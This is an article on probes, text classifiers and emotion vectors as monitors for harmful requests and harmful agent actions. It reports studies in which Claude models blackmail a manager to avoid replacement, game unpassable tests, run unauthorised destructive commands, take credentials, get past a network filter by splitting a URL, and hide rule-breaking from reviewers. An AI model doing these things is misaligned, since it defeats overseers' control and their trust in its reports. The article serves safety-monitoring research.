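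Vocabulary alone often predicts the labels in public safety datasets. In *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, Wu and Wei (2026) examined 26 of these datasets and could run a fair vocabulary check on 14. A classifier that used only the counts of words, not their order, had an AUROC between 0.70 and 1.00 on all 14. On seven of them, a probe trained on only 32 examples reached 0.90.

### Twenty-pound notes and stage money

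To make the words less informative, Wu and Wei built their own data from minimal pairs, which are pairs of texts that differ only in the part that decides the label. In one pair for general harm, a user who wants to counterfeit currency asks which home printer "turns out passable twenty pound notes". The harmless version replaces "twenty pound" with "stage money", so the user wants a prop.

Claude wrote the pairs, starting from harmful requests in public collections. A program counted words that often appeared in only the harmful or only the harmless request, so that later pairs could use them in the other. Some of these clues remained after a round of corrections. Among about 523,000 pairs, those with "never" only in the harmful request still outnumbered those with it only in the harmless request by 7,377. The two requests typically differ by seven words, so many pairs are less alike than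 the counterfeiting pair. In about 5% of pairs, the result of a separate check of each request didn't match the label, mostly because the supposedly harmful request seemed too mild. The researchers kept those pairs.

They then trained probes on Qwen2.5 models of seven sizes, using the all-layer design of Cunningham and colleagues. The table shows roughly how many labelled requests each of four models needed to reach a given AUROC on general harm.

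| Model size (parameters) | Labels for an AUROC of 0.90 | Labels for an AUROC of 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 560,000 | Not reached with 1,000,000 |
| 3 billion | 1,400 | 28,000 |
| 7 billion | 920 | 19,000 |
| 72 billion | 120 | 790 |

Probes on large models can therefore separate many requests that share most of their words, and they learn to do so from surprisingly few examples. Wu and Wei define the probe's error as E = 1 − AUROC. With a million labels, the error falls as a power of the model's size N, measured in billions of parameters:

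E(N) = A × N^(−α)

For general harm, A is 0.054 and α is 0.41, so doubling the model's size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.41), or about 0.75. The formula gives an error of 0.023 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 0.009 for the 72-billion-parameter model. Every model's measured error was within 0.012 of the fitted curve.

A second formula adds the number of labels, D:

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N)

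With no labels, the last fraction is 1 and the error is 0.5, or chance. As labels accumulate, the fraction shrinks and the error approaches E(N). The √N gives each label more weight on a larger model. The formula fits general harm less well than most of the other tasks tested. With B at its fitted value of 112, it predicts an error of about 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter model with 920 labels, but the measured error was 0.10. The measured counts in the table are therefore a safer guide for planning label collection.

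These results suggest that probes will improve as the models they monitor grow, while a separate text classifier improves only when its developer trains a better one. The models in the main experiments had not yet been trained as assistants, but in a smaller test on true and false statements, such training usually made probes more accurate. Wu and Wei also compared probes only with one another, so a fine-tuned text classifier might separate the twenty-pound notes from the stage money just as well.

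### Cyberattacks and their harmless lookalikes

Kramár and colleagues compared probes with text classifiers on harmful and harmless requests that are hard to tell apart. They chose requests for help with cyberattacks because defenders, students and ordinary programmers ask very similar things. Their hard negatives include questions about how attackers broke into the credit company Equifax in 2017, requests to check code for weaknesses and questions from people learning about security. The student's historical question among the five hard cases would be a similar example. Security experts selected and labelled the single-message examples.

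All the probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash and differ mainly in how they combine the tokens:

- The linear probe averages its scores over every token.
- The attention probes pass each activation through a small neural network and then take several weighted averages like the one above.
- MultiMax probes keep the highest-scoring token for each of several learned directions and add up the results.
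- The design that the researchers selected for further tests takes weighted averages within windows of ten tokens and keeps the highest.

A fifth design came from AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly, keeping the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs and settled on one similar to MultiMax.

The text classifiers were three Gemini models given the same prompt. The researchers summarised performance with a weighted error score, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack and 25 times as much as a false alarm on a hard negative.

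| Detector | False positives, ordinary coding requests | False positives, single-message hard negatives | False positives, multi-turn hard negatives | Missed short attacks | Overall weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% | 8.6% | 2.04% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 2.21% |
| AlphaEvolve probe | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% | 9.7% | 2.53% |
| Selected probe | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% | 8.6% | 2.64% |
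| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.7% | 25.5% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 3.71% |
| Linear probe | 1.05% | 11.4% | 8.2% | 13.7% | 6.18% |

The selected probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed the same share of short attacks. The probe flagged less than half as many of the single-message hard negatives, but more than twice as many ordinary coding requests. Which one raises fewer false alarms therefore depends on the mix of harmless requests. If 10,000 of a million harmless requests were hard negatives and the rest were ordinary, Flash would raise about 4,400 false alarms and the selected probe about 7,600. The AlphaEvolve probe would raise about 1,500, so the probe's design matters at least as much as whether the detector uses activations or text.

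Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but their results put Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro ahead of every probe on overall error. The uncertainty is too wide to confirm either ranking. A safer conclusion is that the best probes come close to the two larger Gemini models at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The overall error also includes errors on very long inputs and jailbreaks, which explain much of the linear probe's poor result.

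The probes had an advantage in this comparison because they were trained on labelled cybersecurity examples, while the Gemini classifiers had only a prompt. The researchers tried eight other prompts without much improvement, but they did not fine-tune a text classifier on the same examples. They also monitored only the inputs to Gemini, so their detectors can't detect whether a reply gave the attacker anything useful. Google has since used the findings to put probes into its public Gemini products.

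### Claude at a 0.1% refusal rate

Fine-tuned text classifiers are harder for probes to beat, and Cunningham and colleagues trained two. One started from Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other from an internal model about a third of Haiku's size. The probe read every layer of the larger Claude Sonnet 4. All three detectors judged whole exchanges. The researchers set each detector's threshold to give a 0.1% refusal rate on WildChat, then tested it on about 7,000 exchanges in which hired attackers sought help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

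Training the probe raised a difficulty, because each label covers a whole exchange while the probe has to score every token as the reply appears. Two exchanges may open with the same harmless sentences before one of them turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 0.5 on that shared opening, since half of its labels call it harmful. The researchers instead weighted the training penalty at each position by the probe's own current score z, before σ is applied:

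wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

If the scores at three successive positions are −3, −1 and 2, the weights are about 0.01, 0.05 and 0.95. In a harmful exchange, training therefore focuses almost entirely on the positions where the harm seems to be, and the probe does not have to flag the opening. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises any confident false alarm. During training, the researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens. Leaving out both the weighting and the averaging gave the worst results.

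The finished probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. It stopped more than the smaller text classifier and almost as many as the one built from Haiku. This is stronger evidence for probes than the Gemini comparison, because the text classifiers were also trained on labelled examples. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. Developers who set the threshold using everyday conversations can miss these false positives, which would affect chemists and biologists.

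### Different errors and cascades

Combining detectors helps when they miss different attacks. Suppose two detectors each miss 10 attacks in 100. If they miss the same 10, using both catches no more attacks than using one, but if their misses are unrelated, only about one attack in 100 gets past both.

Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's ranking of the attackers' exchanges agreed less with the Haiku classifier's than the two text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with the Haiku classifier's stopped more attacks than using either detector alone or combining the two text classifiers. The researchers tuned the weights of these averages on the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did almost as well.

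The probe may make different errors from the text classifiers because it relies on Sonnet 4, a larger model than either of them, rather than because it reads activations. A text classifier built from another large model might also make different mistakes. Still, McKenzie and colleagues found that adding even a weak text monitor with 1 billion parameters improved on the probe alone. Gao also measured a gain from adding a word-based classifier.

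A cascade gets much of this benefit with less compute by running the text classifier on only some cases. The three groups chose those cases differently. McKenzie and colleagues sent on the conversations whose probe scores were closest to the median, then averaged the probe and classifier scores. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion parameters worked as well as running that Llama on all of them. This rule suits a test set in which half the cases are high-stakes, because the median score then falls at the boundary between the high-stakes cases and the rest. Nearly all real traffic is harmless, so conversations near the median would be plainly harmless too, and the rule would send the wrong cases to the classifier.

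Kramár and colleagues set two thresholds for the probe's score. The probe clears requests that score below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and refers the rest to Gemini. When it referred 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combined system had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cheaper setting also had a lower error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of Flash's cost. Most of these differences in error are within the margin of error.

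In the system that Cunningham and colleagues built for production, every exchange that scores above a single threshold goes to a text classifier, and the final score combines both detectors:

z = 0.55 × z(probe) + 0.45 × z(classifier)

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier can outweigh a moderately confident probe. The researchers hired attackers to test this system and three earlier ones that used only text classifiers.

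| System | Relative computing cost | Serious attacks found | Attackers' queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and response classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 |
| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 |

The counts in the last three rows are too small to show that the probe made the system safer, but they suggest that the system kept the exchange classifier's protection with about a fortieth of the computation. Some of that reduction came from newer models and more efficient software, while adding the probe cut computation by a factor of about eight. In a month of real traffic, the system would have refused 0.05% of queries.

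### Where a fear vector would stand

A fear vector would need as little compute as the probe, since projecting onto it takes the same few operations per token. It also needs no harm labels to build, though the table of label counts suggests that this is a smaller advantage than it seems. On a model with 72 billion parameters, the probe needed only 120 labelled requests to reach an AUROC of 0.90 on minimal pairs. An operator would need at least that many to choose a threshold for the fear vector and check its errors.

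If a fear vector and a linear probe read the same tokens in a layer and combine them in the same way, the fear vector can't detect harm better than the best possible probe, a limit similar to the information ceiling. This is because a probe can use any direction in the layer, including the fear direction. With plenty of labels from representative traffic, a trained probe should come close to the best direction. A fear vector could therefore do better only where labels are scarce, or where the harmful requests differ so much from the training examples that the probe has learned the wrong direction.

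The minimal pairs would make a good test. A fear vector would probably score the requests about twenty-pound notes and stage money alike, because neither puts anyone in danger, but it might separate a request about poisoning a relative from one about poisoning rats. A researcher could run a fear vector, a harm probe and a fine-tuned text classifier on the same pairs at the same false positive rate, then add the fear vector's score to the text classifier's to see whether the combination catches harmful requests that the classifier alone misses.

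## Fear-like signals when an agent is about to cause harm

An agent given an innocent task can still do damage while carrying it out. In experiments on two Claude models, some harmful acts went with signs of distress and others with signs of ease, so an operator using emotion vectors to predict such acts would not know in advance whether to treat a high reading or a low one as the warning. Emotion vectors are still a natural candidate for this use because steering with them changes what Claude does.

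### Blackmail under pressure

Sofroniew and colleagues used a test in which Claude plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that the company is about to restrict or replace it and that Kyle, the manager in charge of the change, is having an affair. Nobody suggests using the affair against Kyle. The researchers tested an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the finished model recognised the scenario as a test so readily that it did not blackmail anyone.

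In one run that ended in blackmail, the reading on the "desperate" vector stayed low while Alex read routine company news. It first jumped at an email in which Kyle begs a colleague to keep the affair private, before Alex had read about any restrictions on itself. A monitor might therefore have raised its first alarm over Kyle's despair. The reading rose again when Alex learned of the restrictions, and it stayed high while Alex worked out that seven minutes remained and decided to act, although the threatening email Alex wrote was polite and deniable.

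To test whether this pattern was general, the researchers wrote six versions of the scenario and ran each one fifty times. The versions that led to more blackmail had higher "desperate" readings and lower "calm" readings, both on the scenario text and at the colon before Claude's reply. All fifty runs of a version share the same text up to that colon, so each of these measures has only six values, one per version. An operator could use them to tell which scenario is riskier, but not which of the fifty runs will end in blackmail. Readings averaged over Claude's own words vary between runs and showed a similar pattern, but they are available only after Claude has written the reply.

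In a few runs with very low "calm" readings, Alex emailed the whole company about the affair instead of blackmailing Kyle. These runs were labeled as free of blackmail, so anyone who scored a monitor against those labels would count a correct alarm as a false one.

The researchers then steered the model throughout the scenario. They expressed steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of an activation, so a strength of 0.05 adds a vector 5% as long. The table gives the results for a version in which a newer AI system is about to replace Alex.

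| Steering at strength 0.05 | Runs ending in blackmail |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| "Desperate" added | 72% |
| "Calm" subtracted | 66% |
| "Desperate" subtracted | 0% |
| "Calm" added | 0% |

With "desperate" added, Alex's written reasoning became frantic, and Alex concluded that threatening Kyle was its only chance of survival. A text classifier could have detected this reasoning without using the activations.

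Subtracting the "nervous" vector also increased blackmail. Alex's reasoning became confident and included few moral reservations, whereas in ordinary runs it usually included ethical concerns even when Alex went on to blackmail. Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so an unpleasant emotion alone is not enough to increase it. Adding "angry" increased blackmail up to a strength of about 0.025, after which the rate fell. At 0.1, Alex angrily exposed the affair to everyone, giving up its leverage.

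Nervousness and desperation are both tense, unpleasant states, yet adding one had the same effect as removing the other. So an operator who averaged several fear-like vectors into a single score could cancel out the signal. Keeping the vectors separate may also be difficult, because many of the fear vectors in Hollowell's study peaked on the same passages.

### Cheating without visible desperation

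Reward hacking means earning credit for a task in a way that defeats its purpose. Sofroniew and colleagues studied it with seven programming tasks whose tests no legitimate solution can pass. In one, Claude must write a function that can add up a list of 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second. Python's built-in function took about five times as long.

The lists in the tests happen to be evenly spaced, so there is a shortcut. The sum of n evenly spaced numbers is

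sum = n/2 × (first + last)

For the numbers from 1 to 100, this gives 50 × 101 = 5,050. In one run, Claude wrote a function that checked the first ten numbers in a list and, if they were evenly spaced, applied the formula to the whole list. The function passed the tests, but it would give a wrong answer without warning if the list became irregular after the tenth number.

In an unsteered run that also ended in a hack, the "desperate" reading was low while Claude read the task, rose after the first failed test, and climbed further with each failure. It was high when Claude settled on the shortcut, dropped when the tests passed, and partly rose again while Claude reran them to be sure.

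Across the seven tasks, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers subtracted the "desperate" vector at a strength of 0.1, and about 70% of the time when they added it. The "calm" vector had the opposite effect. Claude cheated about 65% of the time when they subtracted it and about 10% when they added it. On the list task, Claude cheated in 30% of runs without steering, and steering at a strength of 0.05 was enough to raise that to 100% or lower it to zero.

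Claude's writing showed no clear sign of emotion when it cheated with "desperate" added to its activations, but with "calm" subtracted, it interrupted itself in capital letters and asked whether it was supposed to "CHEAT". The "desperate" runs are the best argument for reading activations, because the internal change made cheating far more likely without showing in Claude's tone.

But the researchers induced that desperation by steering the model, so the runs do not show that an unsteered model's desperation would be equally invisible. A text classifier can also use more than tone, because the transcript includes the code that checks ten numbers out of 100,000.

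The "desperate" reading can be high without cheating following. In an ordinary programming session, it rose when Claude noticed that it had used 501,000 tokens and needed to be efficient. An alarm based on this reading would go off whenever a long job ran low on tokens.

### Relaxed before the damage

Developers publish safety documents called system cards with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected partners, examines a more mundane kind of harm. During programming work inside the company, early versions sometimes took steps that were hard to undo and that the user had not authorised. For example, they deleted files, overwrote a colleague's work, and changed a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question.

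The researchers cut off real transcripts just before the destructive step and repeatedly had the model continue from there. It was less likely to do damage when it first wrote out some reasoning. Adding vectors for emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made it reason less and do more damage. Adding vectors for frustration and paranoia had the opposite effects, as did adding persona vectors for traits such as "cautious" and "perfectionist".

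Anthropic had not expected pleasant emotion vectors to increase the damage. It tentatively suggests that people in a bad mood tend to ruminate and feel less able to act. If the model works similarly, unpleasant vectors push it to stop and reason, while pleasant ones push it to carry out the task.

The researchers also took readings without steering, which matter here because steering results alone are weak evidence about detection. On the turns before a destructive command, readings on the pleasant emotion vectors were higher on average than on comparable turns in similar transcripts where the model went on to reason harmlessly. Readings on the unpleasant emotion vectors and the vectors for careful personas were lower. This is the most direct evidence that a low reading on something like fear can precede harm.

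All the harmless turns in this comparison led to a pause for thought, so the readings may predict whether the model will pause rather than whether its next command will do damage. Agents run many harmless commands without pausing, and those might follow equally relaxed readings. The results are also average differences, so an operator cannot use them to work out how many destructive commands a threshold would catch or how many harmless ones it would flag.

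If thinking first prevents the damage, an operator may not need to monitor the activations. A program could check whether the model wrote any reasoning before a command that deletes or overwrites something, or ask the user to confirm the command.

Overeager work of this kind may be a more everyday risk than blackmail. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that monitoring of internal use caught the model occasionally trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions and, more rarely, trying to access a service illegitimately. These attempts occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs. The model made them to complete the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own.

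### A warning that can also suggest the act

Researchers also used a sparse autoencoder on Mythos Preview. This is a second network that learns to break each activation into a small number of components from a large dictionary. Each component, or feature, has its own direction, and researchers name it based on the passages where it is most active. The autoencoder finds these features without the researcher-chosen words that emotion vectors start from.

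In one session, a user asked the model to fix a bug and submit the change with a digital signature, but the model lacked the credentials to sign it. When the user objected that it had managed to sign before, the model searched the computer for credentials, then tried to extract them from the memory of a running program. A feature for unsafe and risky code was active on and off throughout, and peaked when the model proposed tools for reading that memory.

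Subtracting this feature made the model work by ordinary means, without considering the search. Adding it also reduced the search, but because the model declared the task unsafe and refused. In some other settings, adding a moderate amount increased the misbehaviour, and refusals became the main response only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that such features represent both the forbidden act and its badness, so a weak signal makes the model consider the act while a strong one makes it refuse.

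If that is right, a medium reading could indicate more danger than a high one, even on a feature that plainly concerns danger. The feature is loosely connected with emotion. The ten emotion vectors closest to it all represent unpleasant, intense emotions, but even the top three, "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged", have a similarity of only 0.13.

Another feature, for guilt over moral wrongdoing, became active over something minor. A training task required the model to delete some files, but a bug had left it without a deletion tool, so it emptied them instead. This was a valid solution, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions. That concern justifies examining the training task, but hardly justifies stopping an agent.

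### Desperation in Mythos Preview

The welfare section of the Mythos Preview card describes a pattern much like the one in Sonnet 4.5. When the model kept failing at a task, its readings for emotions such as "desperate" and "frustrated" rose, and in some cases they were high before it cheated or otherwise misbehaved.

In one example, a user asked the model to prove an inequality that it could not prove as stated. The "desperate" reading rose as its attempts failed. The reading dropped when the model switched to proving only a trivial case, with the free variables set to zero, and jumped again when the model briefly expressed doubt that this would work. Readings for "hopeful" and "satisfied" then rose as the model confidently presented its final proof, which was wrong.

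A detector that checked the activations only when the model submitted its answer would have detected signs of hope and satisfaction. A monitor that recorded earlier readings would have to look for a fall in the signal as well as a rise.

In the other example, the model's tool for running commands returned no output. The model tried 847 times, with increasingly strange workarounds. The "frustrated" signal peaked early, "desperate" built up gradually, and "sorry" rose at the end as the model drafted an apology for being unable to answer. The "desperate" signal was strong in this session, but the model still admitted honestly that it had failed.

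Signs of distress in such readings sometimes helped Anthropic's staff find badly framed training tasks, which they could then fix.

### Why one threshold cannot serve both cases

Harmful replies can also be warm. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude a message from a user who believed that their paintings predicted the future. Claude normally disagrees politely, but when the researchers added the "loving" vector, it told the user that their art connected past, present and future. When they subtracted the "calm" vector, Claude swore at the user and demanded that they see a psychiatrist immediately. Either reply could hurt someone who is unwell. In transcripts without steering, the "loving" signal was strongest on the most indulgent parts of Claude's replies.

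| Harmful act | Model | Changes that made it more likely | Evidence from readings without steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Early Sonnet 4.5 | More "desperate", less "calm", less "nervous" | Six scenarios, for "desperate" and "calm" only |
| Cheating on programming tests | Sonnet 4.5 | More "desperate", less "calm" | Example transcripts, for "desperate" |
| Destructive commands | Early Mythos Preview | More "peaceful" or "relaxed", less frustration or paranoia | Average differences before the command |
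| Agreeing with false beliefs | Sonnet 4.5 | More "loving", "happy" or "calm" | Example transcripts, for "loving" and "calm" |

The table does not include the "afraid" vector. The closest vectors it does include are nervousness and paranoia, and low levels of both went with more harm. If fear behaves the same way, an alarm for high fear would not go off before a confident agent's blackmail or a relaxed agent's deletions. Desperation showed the opposite pattern, so an alarm for low distress would miss the cheating.

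An invented example shows how serious this could be. Suppose that a single scale runs from relaxed to distressed, and that readings from harmless sessions follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Readings average 2 in sessions with cheating and −0.5 in sessions with destructive commands, with the same spread. The operator can accept alarms on 1% of harmless sessions.

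| Alarm rule | Cheating caught | Destructive commands caught |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2.33 | 37% | 0.2% |
| Above 2.58 or below −2.58 | 28% | 2% |

Flagging both unusually high and unusually low fear-like signals catches fewer cheating cases than flagging only high ones, and almost no more destructive commands. In this example, the signal is only slightly lower in a destructive agent than in an ordinary one, so no low threshold separates them well. The real difference might be larger or smaller.

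An operator could instead use different rules in different situations. High desperation would count as a warning when an agent keeps failing, and low caution would count when it is about to run a command it cannot undo. The monitor would first have to identify the situation from the transcript or another probe, and that step might contribute more to detecting harm than the desperation or caution signal does.

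### Emotions or situations

Peiris argues that these opposite signs suggest a problem with emotion-based monitoring itself, and proposes two hypotheses about what the vectors measure.

Under the functional-emotions hypothesis, the model has internal states that influence it in some of the ways emotions influence people, whether or not it feels anything. Desperation, for example, narrows the options the model considers and pushes it towards extreme measures.

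According to the situational-contexts hypothesis, the objection described earlier, the vectors pick up features of a situation rather than emotions. Peiris adds that the model then does what usually follows such a situation in its training text. For example, an agent that is running out of options takes extreme measures, and an agent with good tools and a clear path goes ahead. On this view, the "desperate" and "relaxed" readings accompany these actions but don't cause them.

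| | Functional emotions | Situational contexts |
|---|---|---|
| A high "desperate" reading means | A state that pushes the model towards extreme acts | The model has few options left |
| Steering towards calm should | Remove part of the cause | Work only where calm goes with a safer situation |
| Emotion vectors would miss | Harm that no emotion drives | Harm in situations that people seldom describe emotionally |
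| A monitor should read | Emotion vectors | Directions for features of the situation |

Paranoia is an emotion and perfectionism is a character trait, yet adding either one made the model more careful with destructive commands. Peiris argues that both could be putting the model into the same context, one that calls for caution. But Anthropic's explanation also covers this result, since anything that makes the model stop and think should make it more careful.

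Peiris also thinks that if the vectors represent emotions, it is odd that "satisfied" rose while the model presented a wrong proof. This is less odd if the vectors follow what the model treats as true, since a student who mistakenly believes a proof is finished is also satisfied.

Peiris argues that if desperation had caused Sonnet 4.5 to cheat, adding more of it would have made Claude visibly desperate. Claude stayed composed while cheating, but adding desperation did make it visibly desperate in the blackmail scenario, so the composed transcripts are not the general rule. Peiris also writes that steering with desperation changed the tone of the output but not the outcome, whereas Sofroniew and colleagues reported much more cheating with no visible change in tone.

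The strongest argument for the situational account is that it explains all the episodes with one mechanism, whereas the emotional account needs a different emotion for each. Peiris objects that the emotional account is hard to prove wrong if it can always name another emotion. The same objection applies to the situational account, because a researcher can usually describe a situation to fit whatever the model did. Neither account deserves much confidence until it predicts a reading that nobody has taken yet.

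### The test on concealment

Peiris proposes such a reading. The Mythos Preview card describes two episodes in which early versions of the model broke a rule and then hid what they had done.

In the first, the model needed to edit files it didn't have permission to edit. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run with unauthorized privileges, and called this method "sneaky". It also made the code erase itself afterwards, and wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean.

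In the second case, the model was told not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. It accidentally ran too broad a search, which returned the answer anyway. The model submitted that answer without mentioning the leak, and widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspiciously precise.

Anthropic examined both episodes with autoencoder features and with an activation verbaliser, a model trained to describe an activation in words. The verbaliser can invent details, so its descriptions are only clues to the model's reasoning. In the second episode, no worrying feature was active when the model wrote the search, which suggests an honest mistake. Features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, and features for avoiding suspicion became active when the model chose the margin of error. The card gives no emotion-vector readings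 for either episode.

Peiris would take those missing readings. The first episode is the better test because it has two phases. The verbaliser described something like mounting excitement while the model built the exploit, and a purely strategic concern with detection while it hid what it had done. The functional-emotions hypothesis predicts emotional readings throughout both phases, whereas the situational hypothesis predicts that they will go flat during the cover-up while the concealment features stay active.

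Using the same tools, researchers could measure how closely the concealment features line up with the emotion vectors, as Anthropic did for the risky-code feature. They could also run the autoencoder on the sessions in which the model kept failing. If cheating features became active before the "desperate" reading rose, or at the same time, desperation would look more like a by-product than a cause.

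A model with functional emotions might still conceal things without any of those emotions being active, so flat readings would not rule them out. Either way, flat readings would be a problem for an operator, because the monitor would have missed a model covering up its own misconduct. Clear readings would be encouraging, but two episodes are too few to establish a detection rate, and ordinary sessions might produce the same readings.

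### Boredom and hidden rule-breaking in a later model

Two months later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, described much broader monitoring. During most of the later training, the company ran probes for dishonesty, reward hacking, emotions and other concerns on every transcript. A Claude-based system sorted the highest-scoring transcripts, and people reviewed the most worrying ones.

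An emotion probe for "feeling bored" did detect a case of reward hacking. The model was working on code whose saved history contained the finished reference solution. It was not forbidden to look at the solution, and used it to match what it expected the grader to want. It did not mention the solution in its report to the user. Anthropic calls the finding unexpected, and an operator who expected fear or desperation to signal harm would not have set an alarm for boredom.

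Other emotion probes flagged transcripts that did not involve harm by the model. The "feeling anxious" probe picked out a conversation in which a furious writer swore at the model over drafting errors, and the "feeling resigned" probe picked out a long programming session that the model ended early. Like the training transcripts from Sonnet 4.5, these examples come from the top of the ranking, so they do not show how often an alarm would be right.

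The card also includes a case that resembles the concealment episodes. The model's instructions forbade direct internet access, and a filter blocked its first attempt. The model then split the web address into fragments that the filter would not recognise, but in its written reasoning it described this step as a check on whether the network was reachable. A newer verbaliser described the fragments as a trick to get past the filter. The published analysis includes no emotion readings, so it doesn't answer Peiris's question.

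### Harmful content and unsafe tool use

A monitor that looks directly for harmful actions has a related problem, because more than one direction may be involved. In *Agent Safety from Within* (September 2026), Jiao and Anderson distinguish harmful content, which is visible in a request or an action, from unsafe tool use, which depends on the rest of the interaction. If a user asks an agent only to review an invoice and the agent pays it, the payment may name the right company and amount, and no single message looks harmful.

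The researchers collected matched pairs of agent records for each type. In the tool-use pairs, the messages and the final action are identical, and only the description of the tool the agent calls differs. The unsafe version's description lacks some information. In the harmful-content pairs, the scenario and tools are the same, but only one record contains harmful content.

They then measured how often a detector gave the unsafe record in a pair the higher score, which would happen half the time by chance. The outputs of three guard models ranked more than 70% of the harmful-content pairs correctly, but did no better than chance on tool use. The information was still present inside the models. A direction built from the average difference between unsafe and safe records ranked up to 94% of held-out tool-use pairs correctly inside the guard models, and up to 98% inside general-purpose models.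 When the researchers removed the same information from the description of a tool that the agent never called, accuracy fell to near chance.

That control makes the finding more convincing, but the pairs cover only a narrow kind of unsafe tool use. The direction might respond to a gap in the tool's description, in which case it would not help detect an unauthorised payment.

The directions for harmful content and unsafe tool use had a cosine similarity close to zero through most layers. Noisy estimates could also produce a similarity near zero, so the researchers split the pairs for each type in half and built a direction from each half. The two directions for each type were similar, with cosine similarities reaching 0.81 in a Qwen model and 0.87 in a Llama model. In all three guard models, each direction also ranked pairs of the other type less accurately than pairs of its own type.

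This limits what any one emotion vector could do. If f is a fear vector of length one, and u and v are two directions of length one at right angles, then

(f · u)² + (f · v)² ≤ 1

A fear vector with a similarity of 0.9 to the harmful-content direction could have a similarity of at most 0.44 to the tool-use direction. A vector halfway between the two directions would have a similarity of 0.71 to each, and training on labelled examples of both types can find a compromise like this. There is no particular reason to expect stories about frightened people to produce one. Jiao and Anderson did not test an emotion vector.

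They did train harm probes on labelled records from six collections of agent behaviour. Their main measure was the F1 score, which combines P, the share of alarms that are correct, with R, the share of unsafe records that the detector catches:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

They calculated it separately for unsafe and safe records, then averaged the two. The table compares their detectors, which read a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, with AgentDoG, the best guard model they tested.

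| Detector | Average score, trained on all six collections | Average score, tested collection left out of training |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDoG, as released | 62.3 | 61.1 |
| Linear probe | 80.7 | 62.6 |
| Probe combining several layers | 86.2 | 65.7 |

The large lead in the first column comes mostly from training on the same kinds of records used in the test. When Jiao and Anderson fine-tuned the Qwen model on the same examples, it scored about 84, between the two probes. On unfamiliar collections, the linear probe was barely ahead of AgentDoG, and a linear probe on a Llama model scored 58.3, below AgentDoG.

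These probes use the Qwen model's activations as it processes a record of what some agent did, not the activations of the agent itself. In one of the collections, the agents included OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini, whose activations the researchers never used. The results therefore show that a second model can recognise unsafe conduct from the record, but not whether the acting model's own activations would give an earlier warning. The researchers scored complete records, whereas an operator who wanted to stop an unauthorised payment would have to run the detector on the unfinished record before each tool call.

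## False alarms and the choice of a threshold

A detector that runs before every tool call has many chances to raise an alarm. Because nearly all the sessions it monitors are harmless, most of its alarms can be false.

Suppose a service handles one million conversations, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor detects 80% of the harmful ones. The monitor then raises 80 correct alarms. The number of false alarms depends on how often it flags the other 999,900 conversations.

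| False positive rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50,000 | 80 | 0.16% |
| 1% | About 10,000 | 80 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | About 1,000 | 80 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 80 | 44% |

The last column comes from a short formula. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false positive rate, then

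share correct = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

At two minutes per alarm, human reviewers would need 36 hours to check the alarms at a 0.1% false positive rate and almost 1,700 hours at 5%. Blocking 50,000 innocent conversations to stop 80 harmful ones would be hard to defend. A 5% rate can still suit the first stage of a cascade, where the share of harmful conversations among those passed on would be 16 times the original share. In Cunningham and colleagues' trial on real traffic, the second stage cleared more than 99% of the cases that the probe passed on.

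Test sets often hide this problem because so many of their examples are harmful. Half the texts that McKenzie and colleagues used were high-stakes, so at a 1% false positive rate, about 98% of their best probe's alarms would be correct. On the million conversations above, with the same false positive rate and the same detection rate of 43%, about 0.4% of its alarms would be correct. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither their probes nor most of their text monitors could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

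### What AUROC leaves out

As the example with nine requests showed, AUROC does not determine how much harm a detector catches at a low false positive rate, because it gives every pair of harmful and harmless cases equal weight. If harmful and harmless scores both followed bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.922 would catch 64% of harmful cases at a 5% false positive rate, 37% at 1% and 14% at 0.1%. Real scores may not follow such curves, so the actual detection rates could be much higher or lower.

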